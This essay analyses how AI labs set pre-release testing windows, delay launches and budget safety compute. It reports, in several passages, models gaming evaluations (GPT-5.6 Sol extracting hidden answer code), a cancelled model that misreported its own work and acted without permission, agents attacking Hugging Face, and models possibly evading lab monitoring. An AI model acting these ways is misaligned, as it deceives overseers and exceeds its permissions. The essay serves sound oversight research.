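If labs based testing time on the work required, testers should generally get longer with stronger or more unusual models. The fairest way to check is to follow one tester over several releases, because different testers do different jobs.

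Up to the summer of 2025, the time OpenAI gave METR for testing looks about right. METR had 7 days with GPT-4.5, about 15 with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5. It then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a low-risk, incremental improvement. A planner who based the schedule on the work required would also choose a shorter window for a smaller step. The Financial Times story might also have led to longer windows, since it gave OpenAI a good reason to treat outside testers more generously in the following months.

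Later figures fit less well. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as advancing the frontier, and ten with Opus 5.5. That was twice as long as it had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but no longer than it had with the incremental OpenAI model. Meanwhile, METR's work had become much harder. By its usual method, the length of the tasks that a model could complete half the time had grown from 2.7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

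The British institute's testing time with Anthropic's models didn't grow overall. It had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". The institute may have needed less time for Opus 4.6 because it chose a narrower question, or it may have narrowed the question because it had less time.

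The best counterargument is that testers now get more out of each day. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. More time with the model wouldn't have answered all of METR's questions, though. METR wrote that outsiders can't check whether models are learning to evade a lab's monitoring without deep access to the lab's internal systems.

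Stronger models reduce these savings, however. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got the estimate of 11.3 hours by counting those attempts as failures. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. To get a better one, it would probably have to repair the tasks and run them again.

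Since late 2025, labs seem to have given testers about two weeks, and sometimes much less, more out of habit than by planning around the work. Two weeks may be the right length for some models, but it's unlikely that anyone calculated the same length for such different ones.

### Did windows shrink when rivals were about to launch?

The Financial Times sources said that competition caused the rush, but the table only weakly supports this. METR's testing windows from 2024 and 2025 are the best to use because the tester stays the same. They were 12 days for o1-mini, 7 each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, 15 for o3, 21 for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

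Three of these models came out in the same month as a rival's model in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in the same month as Opus 4.5. METR had an average of 9.3 days with these three and 16 days with the others. We would expect a difference in this direction if competition shortens testing.

The gap is weak evidence that rivals made a difference, because it could easily be chance and it depends heavily on which o1 model we count. There are 20 ways to pick three windows out of six, and two of them give an average of 9.3 days or less. If rivals made no difference, we would therefore see a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. That figure rises to 30% if we use the 6 days for o1-preview instead of the 12 for o1-mini.

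Sorting the models by month is also crude, because the pressure on OpenAI depended on when it expected rivals to launch. The sorting counts o3 as a model without a nearby rival, yet o3 is the one that the Financial Times sources described as part of a race, and Meta, Google and xAI were all working on models at the time. The British institute's testing periods suggest that competition doesn't shorten testing, since its longest one with Anthropic came in November 2025, a crowded month for releases.

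The main evidence that competition shortens testing windows is therefore testimony. It is better evidence than the dates because the sources worked with OpenAI and could see what was happening, but it covers only one company in the spring of 2025. Anthropic has admitted to time pressure without naming a cause. An internal planning message that linked a testing deadline to a rival's expected launch would be much more convincing than more rows in the table.

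### From results to launch

Labs also need time before release to act on what testers find. OpenAI launched the o1 models three days after METR finished evaluating them on 9 September 2024. For GPT-5, METR shared preliminary results six days before the launch. The British institute finished testing Opus 4.5 three or four days before Anthropic released it. For Sonnet 4.5, testing and any response had to fit into the same seven days.

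In three days, a lab can tighten a filter or rewrite a paragraph of a system card, but it can't retrain a model and test it again. The labs didn't rely only on the final report, since they also had internal results and probably heard about serious problems earlier.

A short gap also does little harm if the lab is really ready to postpone the launch.

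## Do release dates move when safety work is unfinished?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back several models, in most cases after discovering something that alarmed them. Labs much less often delay a release just because their tests aren't finished. The clearest public example is OpenAI's delay of a model that it couldn't have withdrawn after release.

Labs rarely announce launch dates in advance, so the planned dates in the table come from newspapers or from the labs' own accounts. In every case the company itself decided whether to wait.

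| Model | Planned launch | What was unfinished or found | What moved | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Not public | Anthropic was unsure how safe it was | Launch, by about six months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 13 May | A week for the main safety tests | Voice features only | Google held an event on 14 May |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Mid-July | Extra safety tests | Launch, by about three weeks | Moonshot released Kimi K2 |
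| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not public | Apollo's alignment assessment | Nothing known | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not public | Strong hacking ability | Public release | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | "Critical" hacking ability | Nothing known | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that month |
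| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October | Deception, and acting without permission | OpenAI cancelled it | Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1 |
| New Anthropic models, autumn 2026 | Not public | Weak filters against misuse | Some launches, for an unstated time | OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |

### GPT-4o and the week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure to meet the launch date leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

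A member of the team responsible for the tests gave a milder account, saying that one week had been enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

This is good evidence that the launch date determined how long the testing took. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI launched with tests unfinished, because the team apparently finished the tests on its list. Nobody outside the company knows how many tests the list would have included without the deadline.

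Outside experts were still testing GPT-4o after its launch, and OpenAI didn't publish the system card until August. OpenAI also held back the model's new voice features, and in June it postponed their first limited release by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content. Delaying a riskier part of the product while keeping the launch date was a sensible compromise, and much less disruptive than postponing everything.

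Later lawsuits make stronger allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward after learning the date of Google's event and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 accused OpenAI of compressing months of testing into a week to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death.

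If the allegation about Google is true, it would be the most direct known case of a rival's plans shortening safety testing. But the people making it are suing the company, and they may have taken the claim about a single week from the newspaper story. Internal emails about the choice of date would be much better evidence.

### Two later launches that went ahead

The launch of Claude Opus 4.6 is better documented, because the details come from Anthropic's own system card. Anthropic released the model without an alignment assessment from Apollo Research, which had told Anthropic that its work was unfinished. Anthropic's leaders may have been right to consider their other tests sufficient, but they didn't report any delay. OpenAI released a competing coding model the same day, though nothing public shows that this affected Anthropic's choice of date.

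Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Weeks before the rollout, a swarm of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI tightened its internal security in response to early test results and paused some training in response to the attack.

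The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that a lab can get an alarming result and still release the model soon afterwards if it believes its safeguards can contain the danger. It isn't evidence that OpenAI ignores unfinished work, because the tests may have been complete.

### Models that waited

The earliest known delay is Anthropic's. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event, the company's chief executive said it had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure of its safety properties, or whether it wanted to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March, on the same day as GPT-4. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences".

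This case is only limited evidence that labs wait for safety work, although being unsure whether a model is safe is close to having unfinished tests. Amodei told the story after the host had asked for proof that Anthropic's mission wasn't just marketing, and there is no published plan from 2022 to check it against. A lab that doesn't want to start a race would also wait, even if its tests were complete. When Anthropic made the decision, no rival had a product like ChatGPT on the market, so the pressure to launch was probably much weaker than it is now.

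OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, is a clearer case. On 11 July, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He didn't know how long this would take, and pointed out that the company couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it on 5 August.

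In this case, OpenAI had set a planned date, gave unfinished tests as the reason for missing it, and reported no alarming result. Before the release, it also trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, a kind of test that the Financial Times had criticised it a few months earlier for neglecting. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay, such as wanting more time to compare its model with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released on the day of Altman's announcement.

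In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model's skill at finding software weaknesses would have helped attackers. It gave the model to a limited group of partners so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic had also found gaps in its own testing, but those weren't its main reason. It never published a launch date, so we can't say how long the public waited. By September it was offering the public a newer model, Fable 5.1.

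The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a test result stopping a launch. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had meant to launch the model within days or weeks. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

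OpenAI confirmed that its newest model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A company might launch a model too early to meet a fixed date like this.

However, OpenAI was in a good position to wait, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, only the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. An agent that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. Often the two kinds of reason don't agree. For example, ordinary customers won't notice if a model is slightly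 too helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

Within about a month, OpenAI released a model with critical hacking skills and cancelled one that deceived its users. OpenAI may have treated them differently because filters can block many requests for help with hacking but can't make a model honest.

Outside researchers mostly welcomed the cancellation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news", but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate releasing it. Baronchelli added that the public information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. It also doesn't show how bad test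 results must be for OpenAI to cancel a release, so we can't predict what the company would do with a model that did slightly better on the tests.

### What did Anthropic delay in November 2026?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays, and some news reports mixed them up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the six-week delay was to training.

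Amodei's essay confirms the ABC News report. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he writes that pretraining for Anthropic's next model will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, so this model was far from release. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei writes that no incident caused the delay.

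The essay describes two other delays without giving their length. Johnson quotes both passages.

- **Public releases.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required.
- **Use inside the company.** It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, "limiting its use while we continued testing" and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

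Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The pause in public releases is more relevant to release dates than the six weeks that got the headlines, because it shows that unfinished safeguards can postpone a launch, at least by Anthropic's own account. The company had launched Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on time by setting its filters to block too much. It presumably decided that this wouldn't work again, either because the filters missed too many attacks or because they would have blocked too many legitimate users. Amodei didn't name the postponed models or give their original dates, so outsiders can't check how long the delays were.

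The internal delay is the closest of the three to a case of unfinished testing. Anthropic hadn't finished testing the model, so it limited who could use it. This is an improvement on the 24-hour review Anthropic held before wide internal use of Mythos Preview. But delaying internal use was easier than moving a launch date, because no customer was waiting for the model and no rival could see it.

The training delay will provide a better test in January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. If training starts in January even though the work is behind schedule, the delay was fixed at six weeks regardless of progress. An extension would suggest that the date depends on the work.

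### Why bad results stop more launches than unfinished tests

After a bad test result, a lab knows that a model has a problem, but while a test is unfinished, it knows only that there might be one. Even a lab that takes safety seriously could therefore delay a release over a bad result but not over an unfinished test, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new models have a problem serious enough to stop a launch. Ten days of testing would reveal the problem in five of them, and 25 days would reveal it in nine. A lab that tests each model for ten days cancels five launches and has 95 models left, of which five are still dangerous. Another 15 days of testing would catch four of those five, but the lab would have to delay all 95 launches to catch them:

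95 delays / 4 dangerous models caught ≈ 24 delays for each one

Finishing the tests is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous launch does at least 24 times as much harm as a 15-day delay. If three quarters of the harm falls on people outside the company, a selfish lab would finish the tests only if the total harm was at least 95 times the cost of the delay. If a test had already revealed a serious problem, the same lab would hold the model back if the harm was more than four times the cost of doing so.

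OpenAI may have waited for tests of its open-weight model because it cannot add filters to a model, or withdraw it, once people have downloaded it. It can do both to an ordinary model after launch, which limits the harm if testers have missed something.

Executives probably find it easier to launch with tests unfinished than after a bad result. Launching after a bad result means overruling a written warning, which could later turn up in a lawsuit. When tests are unfinished, there is often no such document. A tester who asks for two more weeks also can't promise to find anything, while the product team can name the customers who are waiting.

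If a lab stops launches only for bad results, it can get fewer bad results by testing less. In the example, the lab cancels five launches after ten days of testing and would cancel nine after 25. The shorter tests make its models look safer and its schedule more reliable. So the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is reassuring about how OpenAI responds to the problems it finds, but it is little evidence that OpenAI allows enough time to find them.

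Training pauses have the same limitation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both pauses were costly and came after something had already gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

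### What does a delay cost?

A lab that postpones a model may lose customers, but announcing the delay can improve its reputation. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, less than two weeks after the company went public. Shares in a newly listed company can jump for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, though it suggests that they weren't alarmed by it.

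Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that labs will benefit from being cautious. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after job candidates told them about its appeal. Customers and the media, he adds, sometimes have a similar effect. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record more mixed. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into its decision.

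A delay that benefits the company can still make people safer. But if the benefit depends on publicity, a lab's announced delays are a poor guide to what it does without public attention. Announced delays may also depend on the public mood. Nolan writes that by September 2026, the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety without losing customers to the other's better models. OpenAI had much less to gain from announcing a delay to GPT-4o in 2024.

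Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading labs may sincerely want a slower pace but would also find it strategically useful. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was going to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Neither had inside evidence, and the published facts fit both views.

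People also disagree about how much the six-week delay matters. Amodei calls it very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the underlying model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues while pretraining waits, so Anthropic may recover much of the lost time. The two assessments measure different things, and the delay could shrink Anthropic's commercial lead while hardly slowing the technology.

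A company in the lead can also wait more easily, as the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts for teams that know each other's capabilities. Anthropic first delayed a release before the chatbot race had begun. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it already had a new model on sale, and Anthropic announced its later delays after OpenAI had slowed down. The most convincing evidence that safety work can outweigh competition would be a lab that waited even though it was clearly behind and had nothing new to sell, but none of the well-documented cases fits that description.

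### Delays that nobody hears about

The public record probably leaves out many delays. A lab that hasn't announced a launch date can take an extra month to test a model without anyone outside noticing. It may prefer not to disclose the delay, because rivals would learn that they have more time and customers might suspect that something is wrong.

Labs are holding back some models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed this was possible, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that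 could slow its releases.

So a short list of announced delays doesn't show that labs almost never wait. But labs are holding these models back mainly because of what the models can do and how hard they are to control, rather than because a test needs another two weeks. Employees who knew the possible consequences of releasing them told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which suggests these employees don't expect the delays to last.

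Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger either, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. If a lab postpones a public launch but lets thousands of employees and agents use the model in the meantime, it delays only some of the risk.

Rushed launches can also go unseen. The public learned about GPT-4o's week of tests because employees talked to a newspaper, and about Apollo's unfinished work because Anthropic chose to publish it. Before testing each model, a lab could record the planned launch date and the list of tests, then publish both after the launch along with any changes. This would clear up much of the uncertainty, because outsiders could count how often the date moved and how often the list got shorter.

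## How are safety budgets set?

A lab that refuses to move a launch date can still assign more people and computing power (compute) to testing. Outsiders know little about how labs decide these amounts. The best-known figure is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to one safety problem, which OpenAI made without giving any estimate of what the work would need.

### What counts as safety spending?

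A safety budget usually pays for staff, compute, outside testers and security, but it is often unclear what belongs in it because some safety work also has commercial benefits. Protecting a model from theft keeps the public safer and also protects trade secrets. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and easier to sell.

Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of compute, half for customers and half for research. Safety research takes 20 units, testing new models takes 10, and filters and monitoring take 70. The lab can truthfully report that safety takes 2% of its compute if it counts only safety research, or 10% if it counts all three. It can also report 6% by counting safety research and testing as a share of its research compute.

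Safety's share of research compute can also change even if the safety work stays the same. If the lab starts a huge training run, the share falls, even though the safety teams have as many chips as before.

### The cost of waiting

The largest cost of safety work is often the delay to the launch. In an invented example, a lab earns $150 million a day and expects its next model to raise that by 10%. Half of the extra revenue would go to serving customers. The testers ask for 25 days instead of 10.

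| Cost of 15 more days | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 people × $3,000 × 15 | $2.7 million |
| Computing power | $400,000 × 15 | $6 million |
| Outside testers | Flat fee | $1 million |
| Delay | $15 million × ½ × 15 | $112.5 million |

The testing costs $9.7 million. The delay costs more than eleven times as much, but it wouldn't normally appear in a safety budget because nobody sends an invoice for it. A lab can therefore approve everything in the safety team's budget and still refuse the team the time it wants, which would cost more than anything else it asks for.

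With these numbers, waiting costs more than testing even if the new model raises revenue by only 1%. But the cost of a delay is hard to estimate. It could be lower if the product team's sales forecast is too high, or if the lab also postpones the next model, so that this one stays on sale for as long as planned. A delay could also cost more than expected if a rival launches in the meantime and customers leave for good.

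The invented revenue figure is realistic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. He also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't get AI to improve AI. Its leaders may therefore worry more about delaying a model's use inside the company than about losing sales.

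If waiting is so expensive, a lab should be willing to pay for faster testing when the launch can't happen until the tests are done. In the example, doubling the testing bill would pay for itself if it brought the launch forward by two days. If the launch date is fixed, extra compute improves the testing but doesn't bring in revenue any sooner.

In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they let outside testers use a model more than ordinary customers can, but still cap the testers' use. Both mentioned technical feasibility, which may fully explain the caps. If it doesn't, the caps may be meant to save money, but that would be strange if the launch were waiting for the testers' results.

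### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years, though the company said success wasn't guaranteed. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute.

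OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. On Twitter, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

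Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Its regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. One source said the shortage prevented the team's more ambitious work, although it did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

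Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team's share seems to have depended on who could argue for it each quarter, which a fixed percentage should prevent.

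Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

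OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly replied to Leike, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. This change of priorities may be reasonable, but it doesn't explain what happened to the compute.

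Members of the US Senate then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. On 1 August 2024, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. The company told the senators that it had never meant the promise to apply to only one team.

The second wording from 2023 partly supports OpenAI, since it assigned the compute to a problem rather than a team. But that problem was superintelligence alignment, and the announcement described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The promise is much easier to keep if the 20% can be used for any safety work in the company.

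The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave several possible readings. The next table shows the result of applying each reading to 103,000 H100-equivalents, the research group Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute in 2023. An H100 is a common AI chip, and a chip-year is one such chip running for a year.

| Reading | Share of 2023 compute in each of four years | Total chip-years |
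|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 82,000 |
| 5% every year | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 21,000 |
| Mostly at the end | 2%, 2%, 2%, 14% | 21,000 |

The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1–2%, according to Tech Brew. If that means 1–2% of the 2023 compute per year, OpenAI could claim it was on schedule to deliver most of the compute at the end, and nobody could prove otherwise before July 2027.

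Even on the most generous reading, the promised compute became a small share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 17 times as many as in 2023. A fifth of the 2023 total is 1.2% of the 2025 total. Many people, apparently including the senators, understood the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's compute at any given time.

OpenAI's 20% compute commitment was not based on an estimate of what the work would need. OpenAI listed the research it planned, such as using AI to supervise AI and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods would catch them, but gave no compute figure for any of it. The announcement was also a job advertisement, so OpenAI had a reason to choose an impressive number. That incentive doesn't make the commitment strategic misrepresentation, since nothing public shows that OpenAI's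 leaders knew in 2023 that the team wouldn't get the compute.

### What labs disclose now

Labs disclose little about how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded, but only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" staff on a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. xAI didn't respond, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

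Anthropic has been more open about compute. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides compute. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI used about 12%.

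The 6% figure covers only one week, so it can't show a trend, and it records what Anthropic used, not what its safety teams asked for. It may also understate Anthropic's effort, because some safety research needs people more than chips. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising risks, but gives no number.

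Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, and the week in July was typical, a very rough guess is that safety compute cost about $300 million for the quarter, which is less than two days of the company's revenue.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring can be this expensive because a second model has to read what the first one does. OpenAI had already told the Future of Life Institute that it monitored its internal coding agents with a top-level reasoning model set to maximum effort.

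OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring is probably the public figure closest to a budget based on a task. OpenAI presumably designed the monitoring and then worked out the overhead, whereas in 2023 it started by announcing a percentage, also 20%. The two figures have little else in common. The overhead presumably applies only to the systems OpenAI monitors, so it doesn't show what share of the company's compute goes to safety.

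### Should safety get a fixed share?

Several people have proposed a minimum share of resources for safety work. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. More recent proposals mostly concern compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research.

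ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a quarter of compute once models reach a certain score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. But that share is the result of engineers working out what a reactor needs, and there is no reason to expect an AI lab's needs to add up to the same percentage. The blogger openly calls the figure insufficient and hopes mainly to set a precedent.

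*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research instead. In its example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and 51% goes to serving customers. This avoids defining safety, but someone still has to decide which research improves capabilities. Companies would log every job their chips run, and Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That error would be tolerable for a cap on capabilities research, but a safety programme as large as Anthropic's could fall within it.

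A safety team with a fixed share of the chips, such as a fifth, doesn't have to ask for them again every quarter, when a product team may need them for a launch. Outsiders can also check a fixed share more easily than a long list of tasks, and nobody has to predict how research will go. Gan's economic model gives some support to committing early. Among the fixed-share rules Gan tested, choosing a share before knowing how well safety research works did little harm, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

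In Gan's model, safety compute also doesn't have to slow a lab down. If the lab diverts it from serving customers and uses it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and they concern safety research in general rather than testing before a launch.

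The main problem with setting a safety budget as a percentage of compute is that the budget then depends on the company's size instead of the work. Suppose a list of safety tasks needs 30,000 chips. A 20% share of OpenAI's estimated compute would have been about 21,000 chips in 2023, about 9,000 too few, and 340,000 chips in 2025, more than eleven times the number needed. Stronger models need more safety work, so the list would grow too, but probably not at the same rate as the company's chip purchases.

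Percentages also anchor the discussion. People who have heard 20% may find 6% stingy and 25% generous, although they can't tell from any of these numbers how much testing a model needs. Managers may treat a minimum percentage as a maximum if they feel they have done their duty once they reach it. They can also reach it by reclassifying other work as safety work, such as filters they would have built anyway.

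A lab could also spend a third of its compute on safety and still launch after ten days of testing. Amodei now argues that investing in risk prevention isn't enough, and that capabilities must advance more slowly so that prevention has time to keep up.

A fixed share therefore suits long-term research better than testing before a release. Nobody could have listed every experiment the Superalignment team would need over four years, so reserving a share for it was sensible, but the plan failed because OpenAI didn't define or protect that share. Testers can list most of their work in advance, but they usually lack the time to do it.

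## What has become of the deadlines and conditions in safety frameworks?

Outsiders seldom see how much time or money a lab plans to spend on safety work, but they can read its safety framework. Some frameworks set deadlines, such as a round of tests every three months. Others set conditions, such as not training stronger models until certain safeguards are ready. A lab that sets such a condition is also predicting that its tests will reveal when a model has become dangerous, and that by then it will either have the safeguards or be willing to wait for them.

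Labs have kept some of these promises and were days or months late on others. Anthropic withdrew the most demanding one, its commitment to pause, before it had to pause, citing competition as one reason.

### Four ways to read a changed promise

| Reading | What happened inside the lab | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misjudgement | Staff expected to finish in time and were wrong | A plan from the time, with people assigned, that reached the date |
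| Anchoring | Staff fitted their estimate to a date somebody hoped for | Longer estimates from people who hadn't heard the date |
| Knowing overpromise | Somebody doubted the promise and made it anyway | Doubts written down before the promise, and something to gain from it |
| Sensible revision | The lab learned that the promise was a poor one | A finding made after the promise that would justify the change even if it cost the lab money |

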